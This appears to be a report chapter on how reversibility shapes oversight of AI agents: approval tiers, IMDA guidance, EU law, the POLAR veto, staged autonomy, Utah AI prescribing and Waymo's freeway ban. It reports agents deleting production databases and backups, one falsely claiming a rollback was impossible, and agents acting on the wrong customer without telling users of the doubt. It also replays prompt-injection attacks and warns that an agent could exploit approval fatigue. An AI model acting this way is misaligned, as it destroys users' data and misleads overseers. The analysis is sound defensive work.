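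Zhao and colleagues found consequences of this in a simulated shop, where they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making a request. When the shop's search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Requiring a matching street address before the search returned any account prevented these errors for users who knew their address. The agents still completed about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

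The researchers also gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, and those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, even though doing so would have let the user object in time. Making an action reversible can therefore lead to more mistakes that the user doesn't know to reverse.

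The studies measured whether agents hold back when they have a reason to, but not whether they can classify an unfamiliar action as reversible or irreversible. These abilities are related, but an agent could know that a cancellation is final and still cancel the wrong person's flight.

### Wrong in either direction

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one the software company's customers were using, along with its backups. A deleted database can usually be recovered if there are backups, so someone applying that general rule would have wrongly called this deletion reversible. Before relying on a backup, people need to check that the agent's access can't destroy it.

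The opposite error is to judge a reversible action irreversible. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database and reportedly said that a rollback was impossible, but a rollback worked. If the user had believed the agent and given up, the data could have been lost for good once the saved copies expired.

Before an action is taken, it is safer to wrongly judge it irreversible than to wrongly judge it reversible. In the earlier numerical example, acting was worth 64 if the action could be undone and 25 if it couldn't, and waiting was worth 60. Someone who waits because of the first mistake loses 4 compared with acting, while someone who acts because of the second loses 35 compared with waiting. With these numbers, acting is better only if the probability that the action is reversible exceeds about 0.90.

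That threshold assumes people notice every bad outcome in time. If they might not, the probability that the action can be undone, multiplied by the probability that people notice a bad outcome in time, has to exceed about 0.90.

People should assume that an action is irreversible until it has happened. If it causes harm, they should then assume that recovery is possible until someone competent has tried, because a failed attempt wastes some effort, but wrongly giving up may mean losing the chance to repair the damage. In the meantime, they should stop the agent from making further changes, because new data can overwrite what is needed for recovery.

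In both cases, an agent's statement that an action is or isn't reversible is weak evidence. The review of the tool registry showed that even people who study the question closely disagree about which actions can be fully undone. Successfully restoring a test copy is better evidence than any opinion.

### Treating unknown actions as irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry treats an unclassified tool as irreversible. This default guards against the worse error before an action, which is wrongly assuming that it can be undone, and it requires no estimate of how likely that error is. It also gives developers a reason to show that recovery works, since that evidence can move an action out of the strictest class.

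Whether the rule loses or saves more overall depends on how many unknown actions are irreversible. If nine in ten new actions are reversible, the rule in the numerical example loses 4 on each of the nine and saves 35 on the tenth, for a net loss of 1. For the rule to break even, slightly more than one in ten new actions must be irreversible. An assessor who refuses to risk a loss above 20 needs the rule whatever the proportion, because one wrong guess could lose 150.

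The rule rarely affects an ordinary agent, because most of its actions are familiar. If it takes 1,000 actions a day and 1 percent are new, people have to examine ten, compared with 300 for an open-ended system that takes as many actions but 30 percent of them new. The open-ended system's search will also get faster feedback from familiar actions than from those waiting for review. Unless its designers correct for this, the system will spend more time on familiar actions and produce less of the novelty that justified running it. Applied without exceptions, the rule could resemble the requirement that the Mars rover be certain it could return, which kept it from exploring at all.

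What counts as a new kind of action also matters. If each tool counts as one kind, an agent with a fixed set of tools never does anything new, however strange the programs it writes with them. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, canceling a reservation was a familiar action, and the danger came from choosing the wrong person. Counting each distinct effect as a kind makes the rule cover more dangers, but then almost everything an open-ended system does is unknown. An agent should not classify its own actions, because an agent under pressure to finish quickly would have a reason to describe a new action as familiar.

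Judging an action's surroundings instead of the action itself can reduce the work of assessing new actions. Suppose an agent can write only to storage that keeps every earlier version of each file, and has no permission to delete those versions. Its owner can then restore any file it changes, even if it used a method nobody has seen before. Someone has to test the storage at first and again as it changes, but doesn't have to assess each new method. This covers only what stays in the storage. If another person reads a false number there and acts on it, restoring the file won't undo that person's decision.

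Developers can also rehearse an action on a disposable copy, for example by deleting a copy of a database and checking whether the recovery procedure restores it. The rehearsal is informative only if the copy has the same permissions and backup arrangement as the original. If the agent can delete the real database's backups but not the copy's, a successful rehearsal would give developers false confidence that they could recover the real database.

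With versioned storage and good copies to practice on, an open-ended system can try unfamiliar actions freely, and the default applies only when an effect is about to spread beyond the storage and copies. For an action that affects people, markets or living things, there may be no adequate copy. Someone then has to either forgo the action or accept a risk they can't measure by rehearsing it.

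## Rules that set oversight by how well an action can be undone

An organization whose agents take thousands of actions a day can't debate each one. It needs rules set in advance for which actions go ahead and which stop at an approval gate, a check that holds an action until a person or another rule allows it. Several proposals from 2026 make reversibility part of such rules. They differ on whether to assess a single action, a company's use of an agent or a whole category of AI systems, and on what should happen when an action is hard to undo.

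### Oversight by tier

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts individual actions into four tiers by reversibility and stakes (the harm an action would do if an agent took it by mistake).

| Tier | Risk | Oversight | Example in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Auto | Low stakes and reversible | Logs and periodic audits | Reading an account balance |
| T2, Notify | Medium stakes | Immediate notice to the user, who can revoke the action | Paying a scheduled bill |
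| T3, Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves the action beforehand | Making a transfer above a threshold |
| T4, Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Prohibition, or authorization by several parties | Entering a contract with another firm |

Tiers apply to individual actions, so one agent may pass through several tiers during a single task. Companies can judge stakes by the money at risk or the number of outsiders an action affects. They can judge reversibility by whether an automatic rollback exists, how long it stays available and whether outsiders can see the action. Bahidika sets no values for these measures and requires only that companies document their choices so others can audit them. Two companies could therefore both follow the framework and hold different actions.

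The definitions also conflict with the examples. Bahidika calls sending an email "intrinsically irreversible", which would put it in T4 under the table's wording. Yet the examples place non-critical emails in T2 and messages to outsiders on the user's behalf in T3. These placements are sensible, since few people want an agent that can never send an email, but they depend almost entirely on how much harm the email could do rather than on its irreversibility. The right to revoke a T2 action is also of little use for emails unless the software holds them for a while before sending.

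Bahidika piloted the framework on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. Of these, 41 fell into T4, and 26 of those involved systems with medium or high autonomy. Bahidika considers those 26 the cases that enforcement would most plausibly have prevented or made less serious. However, the pilot scored severity and autonomy but not reversibility, so it provides no evidence about that part of the framework. It also based severity on outcomes, placing incidents in T4 because they had caused tangible harm, which nobody choosing a tier beforehand would have known. And the database omits harmless actions that the same rule would have blocked.

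### Singapore's guidance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, offers best practices to organizations that deploy AI agents. Singapore's minister for digital development announced the first version on January 22, 2026, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports. The revised version, cited here, came out in May.

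IMDA considers reversibility at two points. When an organization decides whether a task suits an agent, reversibility is one of five factors that affect how bad an error would be. The others are the tolerance for error in that field, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems and the range of actions the agent can take. IMDA doesn't weight these factors, so low reversibility doesn't by itself rule out using an agent. Once the agent is running, an action's irreversibility is reason enough to require a person's approval. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. High stakes, unusual behavior and limits that users set for themselves can also trigger approval.

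IMDA also advises that software should deny an action by default if the organization has no approval policy for that kind of action or if no supervisor can be reached. This is stricter than the default in Waghmare and Sufi's tool registry, which lets a person authorize an unclassified action. Under IMDA's default, an open-ended system would have to stop at each new kind of action until somebody wrote a policy for it. IMDA also advises enforcing approvals through the software instead of through instructions to the agent, which the agent may bypass or forget, as happened with the OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's mail.

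One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might apply these rules. Dayos, which automates office software, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. The company first scored every type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
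| 60 percent | Password resets, requests for access | Act without an engineer, once the person who made the request confirms |
| 30 percent | Corrections to links between programs, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10 percent | Security changes, releases of new software to customers | Nothing |

A reviewer checks a selection of the automated requests in biweekly audits, on the reasoning that every action in this group is fully reversible, so errors can do no lasting damage. That seems too confident for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder, the company can withdraw the access after the audit, but it can't retrieve files the employee has already copied. The registry by Waghmare and Sufi also classifies actions by reversibility, but it puts changes to passwords and access rights in class R3 (hard to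 recover), for which they suggest asking a person every time.

The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a similar name but sets out priorities for safety research, agreed on by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They describe it as "not a policy document". A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Reversibility is not one of the ten. Interruptibility is the closest, but stopping an agent prevents further actions without undoing earlier ones.

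### Reversibility in EU law

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 7* gives reversibility a legal role. It allows the European Commission to add new uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI. A new use must belong to an area already on the list and must pose a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights. Paragraph 2(i) tells the Commission to consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. It then makes an exception. Outcomes that damage people's health, their safety or their fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". (This is the wording from before an amendment of July 2026, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it.)

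The exception almost decides the criterion in advance, because a use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and harms of these kinds count as hard to reverse. A company therefore can't keep its product off the list by promising to undo such harms, though it can still point to other criteria, such as the product's benefits or the remedies available under existing law.

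This handles some hard cases well and avoids arguments over whether a repair was good enough. An insurer that corrects a wrongly refused claim a month later, for example, can't call the outcome easily reversible if the patient went without medicine in the meantime. But the exception also treats small and large harms alike. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an address that one stranger saw for a minute falls under the same exception as a diagnosis that thousands of people read.

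Article 7 covers categories of use and doesn't set approval rules for single actions. Its practical effects are also delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act, and duties on Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act has no legal definition of "agent", and that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. They advise companies that build agents to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. This could be a greater obstacle than Article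 7 for an open-ended system in a high-risk use, because the system's behavior is supposed to change, and its developer would have to keep the inventory up to date and be able to trace every change.

| Proposal | What people assess | Role of reversibility | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahidika | Each action | Sets the tier, together with stakes | Notice, approval or prohibition |
| IMDA | A planned use, then particular actions | One of five factors in the impact of a use; irreversibility alone can trigger approval | Limits on the agent, approval by a person |
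| Bengio and colleagues | Research priorities and ten principles for managing agents | Not one of the ten principles | No binding requirement |
| AI Act, Article 7 | A category of use | One of several criteria | Addition to the high-risk list, which brings legal duties |

### POLAR

Under a written policy, someone must still work out whether each action can be undone. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, automated this step for agents that act by calling software tools. For each tool that changes something, a human curator first records how to undo the change and gives the entry a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for their confidence in it. If undoing the action leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the curator also gives that loss a weight $l$.

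| What the curator recorded | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | $w$ |
| People can reverse the action while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action, at a loss | $w(1-l)$ |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Whenever the agent proposes a change, POLAR goes through four steps:

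1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of executed calls, without relying on the agent's own account.
2. It works backward through the proposed calls, latest first, and looks for a recorded undo step for each. Together these form a candidate inverse sequence $\pi$.
3. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, $\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$, where $\phi(u)$ is the score of undo step $u$.
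4. It vetoes the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it found no complete sequence.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes to change a passenger's seat and then sell the passenger an extra bag. Changing the seat back is an exact inverse, and the curator has given it a weight of 0.95. Refunding the bag has a weight of 0.9 and loses a quarter of the price, so it scores $0.9\times0.75=0.675$. The weakest step sets the overall score, so POLAR refuses. If the refund lost only a tenth of the price, the score would be 0.81 and the agent could proceed.

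The 0.675 combines doubt about whether the refund will work with the money lost if it does. Unless the curator has allowed for scale, losing a quarter of a $40 fee also scores the same as losing a quarter of a $4,000 fare. The sequence of undo steps is only a hypothesis about recovery, because POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the action or try out the steps. If the curator records a way to undo a tool's action but overlooks that the tool also notifies an outsider, POLAR can approve a call it should have refused.

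Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with six models and three kinds of business. They attempted 150 runs for each combination. The table shows how much the veto changed the average task reward, the benchmark's score for completing the task correctly. The last column shows how well each model did on the airline tasks without POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Airline reward without POLAR |
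|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 | 0.351 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 | 0.370 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 | 0.660 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models did better on the airline tasks, while the two strongest did worse in five of their six combinations. Retail results fell for every model but one. A plausible reason is that in retail POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are often entitled to request. With GPT-OSS 120B alone, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges.

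These figures don't measure prevented harm, because nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. They reflect a veto only through its effect on the task, whether it stops a wrong booking or a right one. It is also unclear whether searching for a way to undo an action contributed anything. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version came close to refusing every change. It raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. The gains on airline tasks may therefore have come simply from weak agents changing fewer bookings.

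For an open-ended system, the curator would be the bottleneck. POLAR vetoes any tool without an entry because it has no undo step, as the cautious default requires for unknown actions. Every tool the system wrote or acquired would then have to wait until a person had studied it and recorded how to undo its effects.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi came closer to measuring harm in *Can You Undo It?*. They took 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks and worked out which actions various rules would have held for approval. The agent met planted malicious instructions in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

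Their rule, called a session guard, requires approval for every action in classes R2 to R4 (anything people can't fully undo). It also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats each call that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a simpler rule that separates reading from writing, and with one that requires approval only for high-severity actions.

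| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule with only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on how it treats web visits. An agent opens a page by sending the site an address, which can contain stolen data, so the guard treats a visit to an unapproved site as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reading, the guard held the same number of attack actions as the read/write rule, with almost the same number of requests. In these recordings, grading actions by reversibility added almost nothing to a rule that separates reading from writing. The improvement came from recognizing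 that a tool labeled as having no effect can disclose information, and that disclosure cannot be undone.

They also simulated what would happen if software saved a copy of certain private files before the agent added to them. The additions then became restorable and no longer needed approval. This removed 15 approval requests, 14 in runs with planted instructions and only one in a benign run. The guard still held all 29 linked attack actions. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about relaxing approval wherever a backup exists, because a request that interrupts an attack can be useful even when the action is easy to undo.

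A held action can still go ahead if the person who reviews it approves it. The recordings also come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 29 linked attacks don't include 18 others that succeeded. For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their rule would stop every attack or reduce harm in practice.

### How common irreversible actions are

People can examine irreversible actions carefully only if there aren't too many of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common they are. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who run agents on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). About 80 percent of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

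The estimate has several weaknesses. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the data for privacy reasons. Some calls may have been simulations or tests. Anthropic looked at calls one at a time, so it couldn't detect harm that builds up over a sequence. It also sampled calls rather than deployments, so agents that make many small file edits count heavily, and almost half of all calls came from software engineering. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

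An average is also a poor guide to any particular agent. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, the session guard would have held about 22 percent of the calls in benign runs for approval (1,904 of 8,761). The guard holds compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and the recorded agents spent much of their time changing orders and bookings. A company that runs a customer service agent should expect far more approval requests than the 0.8 percent figure suggests. That figure also doesn't show how much harm the 8,000 calls could do. A single call that wiped out a hospital's records would do more harm than thousands that sent unwanted emails.

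### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests start to approve them without looking, a problem called approval fatigue. Bahidika warns that this is also likely when a request comes at a bad moment or with too little context. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its reviewer has one hour to check them, the time for each request depends on how many actions the rule holds for approval.

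| What the rule holds | Requests per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| New kinds of action, if 30 percent are new | 300 | 12 seconds |
| The same share as the session guard in benign runs | 217 | 17 seconds |
| The same share as Anthropic's irreversible calls | 8 | 7.5 minutes |

In seven minutes, a reviewer can open a file or call a customer, but nobody can assess an unfamiliar action in 12 seconds. A rule that treats unknown actions as irreversible could therefore exhaust the reviewers of an open-ended system, and their approvals would soon be a weak check on what it does.

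But reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones cover the harmful actions. In the replay, the rule that required approval only for high-severity actions produced 43 percent fewer requests than the session guard in benign runs. It held nine of the 29 attack actions for review, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped only those nine. With the guard, a tired reviewer who recognized only a third of the attacks would have stopped about the same number.

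Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action an agent takes would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should instead require that people be able to monitor agents and intervene effectively. Its evidence comes from its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, but by 750 sessions the figure is above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping) compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

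The evidence shows how people choose to supervise, but not how much harm either method prevents. Frequent interruptions needn't mean that users are monitoring carefully for danger. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic points out that code is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same habits may not work in medicine or law. Anthropic sells the product and would benefit from looser rules.

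Even so, its argument is convincing for actions that people can reverse. If an agent spoils a file that has a saved copy, a user who notices ten minutes later can restore it, and approving each edit would have taken more attention than fixing the mistake. An irreversible action has to be stopped beforehand, but someone watching a coding agent might see a payment or a deletion only after it had gone through. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, which leaves room to require it for irreversible ones, as IMDA recommends. Organizations can also relax these requirements as they gather evidence about an agent.

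People must be able to judge the requests that remain. IMDA recommends keeping them short and stating the risk clearly, and for high-risk actions it suggests making reviewers write down their reasons before they decide. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example from IMDA's case study, it proposes a command that backs up a database and explains that this is "a read-only operation". That is true of the database, but the command names the backup file by date alone, so it would overwrite any backup that the same command had made earlier that day. If somebody had damaged the database since then, approving the command would replace a good copy with a bad one. A request should therefore identify anything the action could destroy, as well as explain what the action does.

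IMDA also advises organizations to track how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. Very quick answers suggest that reviewers aren't reading the requests. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers reject 1 percent of requests, they may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time, or missing nine in ten errors of an agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Organizations could find out which is happening by planting some bad requests with the actions disabled.

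## Granting autonomy in stages

Under staged autonomy, an organization starts an agent on tasks where its mistakes would be small and repairable. If evidence shows that the agent behaves well, the organization can relax its approval rules and let the agent do more. If later evidence shows that it behaves badly, the organization restricts it again.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices. At first the agent may make 100 payments of at most $50 each, so it can lose at most $5,000, however badly it behaves. If all 100 are correct, the company allows 500 payments of at most $500 each, and the possible loss rises to $250,000. The decision to raise the limit, however, relies on a prediction that the agent will handle larger invoices correctly too.

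### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user and illustrate each with the same agent preparing a research report.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
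| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarizes pages |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | The agent revises its plan after the user comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | The agent asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
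| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else | The agent delivers a finished report |

An autonomy level describes what the person does, not how much harm the agent could do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from the agent's abilities, tools and surroundings. An agent that can use only a calculator might work all day without supervision, so it would have high autonomy but little power. One careless approval could let an agent with many tools do great damage, even if it asks before every step. Feng and colleagues also consider a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as a level 4 agent that needs a simple approval to do so.

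Their view of level 5 fits the proposal for open-ended systems. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified in a closed environment where consequences can't reach the outside world. For example, nobody needs to steer POET's walkers during a run, because they exist only in a simulation. A stage therefore has to specify both the human role and the range of effects the agent can have.

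Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it missed the pass mark, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not what happens when it fails. Two agents that pass without help would both count as level 5, even if one fails by leaving a report unfinished and the other by deleting files.

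### Stepwise release before AI

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC applied the same idea to genetically modified organisms. Under its step-by-step principle, containment decreases and the scale of release increases gradually, and each step goes ahead only if evaluation of the earlier ones supports it. A new maize variety might move from a greenhouse to a small plot, then to larger field trials, and finally to market. As adopted, the directive limited a first consent to sell such a product to ten years and required monitoring afterward. It also let a member state provisionally restrict a product when new information revealed a risk.

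According to the directive's preamble, organisms may reproduce and cross borders whether people release many or few, and the effects may be irreversible. A small trial is therefore a safe first step only if the organisms are unlikely to spread on their own.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out a broader version in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have not used it enough to assess its risks and benefits, and treats its introduction as an experiment on society. He lists 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Several resemble staged autonomy: monitoring the risks, containing them as far as is reasonable, scaling up deliberately, avoiding lock-in, and being able and willing to adapt or stop. Another requires harm to be reversible or, where that is impossible, compensated.

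Other conditions protect the people in the experiment, who should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it. Gradual scaling alone meets none of these conditions. An adult can refuse to sign up for an AI prescription service or leave it later, but a construction worker beside a freeway can't withdraw from a trial of driverless cars.

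### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians handle any other medication. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

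| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Not stated | One physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

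To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. Over the stages, physicians go from approving prescriptions to checking some of them later, but the disease and the type of treatment stay the same. One bad prescription could therefore do about as much harm in stage 3 as in stage 1, but physicians are less likely to catch it in time.

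The choice of acne makes many mistakes repairable. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually stop using it and recover, and weekly check-ins help people notice the irritation. Mistaking skin cancer for acne would be more serious, because stopping the cream would not recover the time lost before cancer treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits user terms that disclaim liability for physical or medical harm, which preserves patients' chance of compensation.

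Because physicians can stop a bad prescription in stage 1, the number of adverse events reflects the AI and the physicians together. Only the agreement rate is good evidence about the AI alone. The system passes if physicians disagree with exactly 5 percent of its prescriptions. At that rate, 400 further patients in stage 2 would receive about 20 prescriptions that a physician would have objected to, and might use them for a week before anyone reviewed them. That may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners.

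The agreement rate also depends on how people count. Another company, Doctronic, runs an earlier Utah pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and 97 percent of the renewals were approved by at least one physician. Asking for a second opinion only after a disagreement can raise the figure but never lower it. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95 percent target. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has begun an independent review.

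A third company, Legion, faces stricter targets. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. It then requires more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterward.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose each prescription has the same probability $p$ of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95 percent confidence:

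$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures among 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 percent | About 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2 percent | About 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6 percent | About 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | About 300 |

If the true failure rate were above 3 percent, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing 100 cases without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But a system that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would still have a 61 percent chance of completing 100 cases without a failure, and an 8 percent chance of completing 500.

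The calculation assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double, to about 6 percent for 100 cases and 1.2 percent for 500. A four-week stage will also miss side effects that take three months to appear. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can show whether the system chooses a suitable drug, but not how patients will use it or how their skin will react.

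The harm of a single failure determines how much evidence is enough. Let $r$ be the residual harm of a failure and $\epsilon$ the expected harm per case that people are willing to accept. To show that $p\,r\le\epsilon$ from a clean record, they need about

$$n\approx\frac{3r}{\epsilon}$$

cases. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a failure that does one unit of harm requires about 300 clean cases, and one that does 1,000 units requires 300,000. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the harm. So a few hundred patients can provide useful evidence about a repairable rash, but very little about a rare death. Staged autonomy works best where reversibility and containment have already made $r$ small.

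### Waymo's retreat from freeways

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also expands in steps. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. By November 2026 the company offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that five of them had freeway service.

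Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, in May, after its cars drove into active construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and it later resumed the rides. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

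On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the agency said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on city streets continued. Potter reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, although KQED describes the California order as covering testing too.

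The retreat was limited to one kind of road and came before anyone was hurt. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. If a regulator had waited for an injury, the first one might have been the death of a construction worker, which no later restriction could have undone. Near misses are a more useful signal for retreat than disasters because they are more common and people can act on them before anyone is harmed.

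Waymo points to an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers across its driverless miles. Its cars could still perform poorly at closed work zones, because most miles don't include one. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Miles on open freeway wouldn't count. For the same reason, the company's overall record couldn't show that its fixes after May had worked.

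The restriction may lead some passengers to switch to human drivers, who cause more injury crashes by Waymo's figures. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline.

### Carrying evidence to the next stage

A clean record limits the failure rate under the conditions in which people collected it. Let $p_k$ be the failure rate in stage $k$, and $\delta_k$ the change in the rate on moving to the next stage. Then

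$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\delta_k .$$

Evidence from stage $k$ bounds $p_k$ but may not bound $\delta_k$. The agent that paid 100 small invoices without error has a failure rate of at most 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate stays the same when the company allows 500 payments of $500, the expected loss is at most about $7,500, even if each failure loses the whole payment. If larger invoices raise the rate by ten percentage points, the limit rises to about $32,500.

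Higher stakes can raise the rate even when the agent stays the same. A thief has little reason to forge a $50 invoice but more reason to forge one for $500, so the second stage may bring attacks that never occurred in the first. Approval fatigue may also set in. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its users' could exploit this fatigue by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

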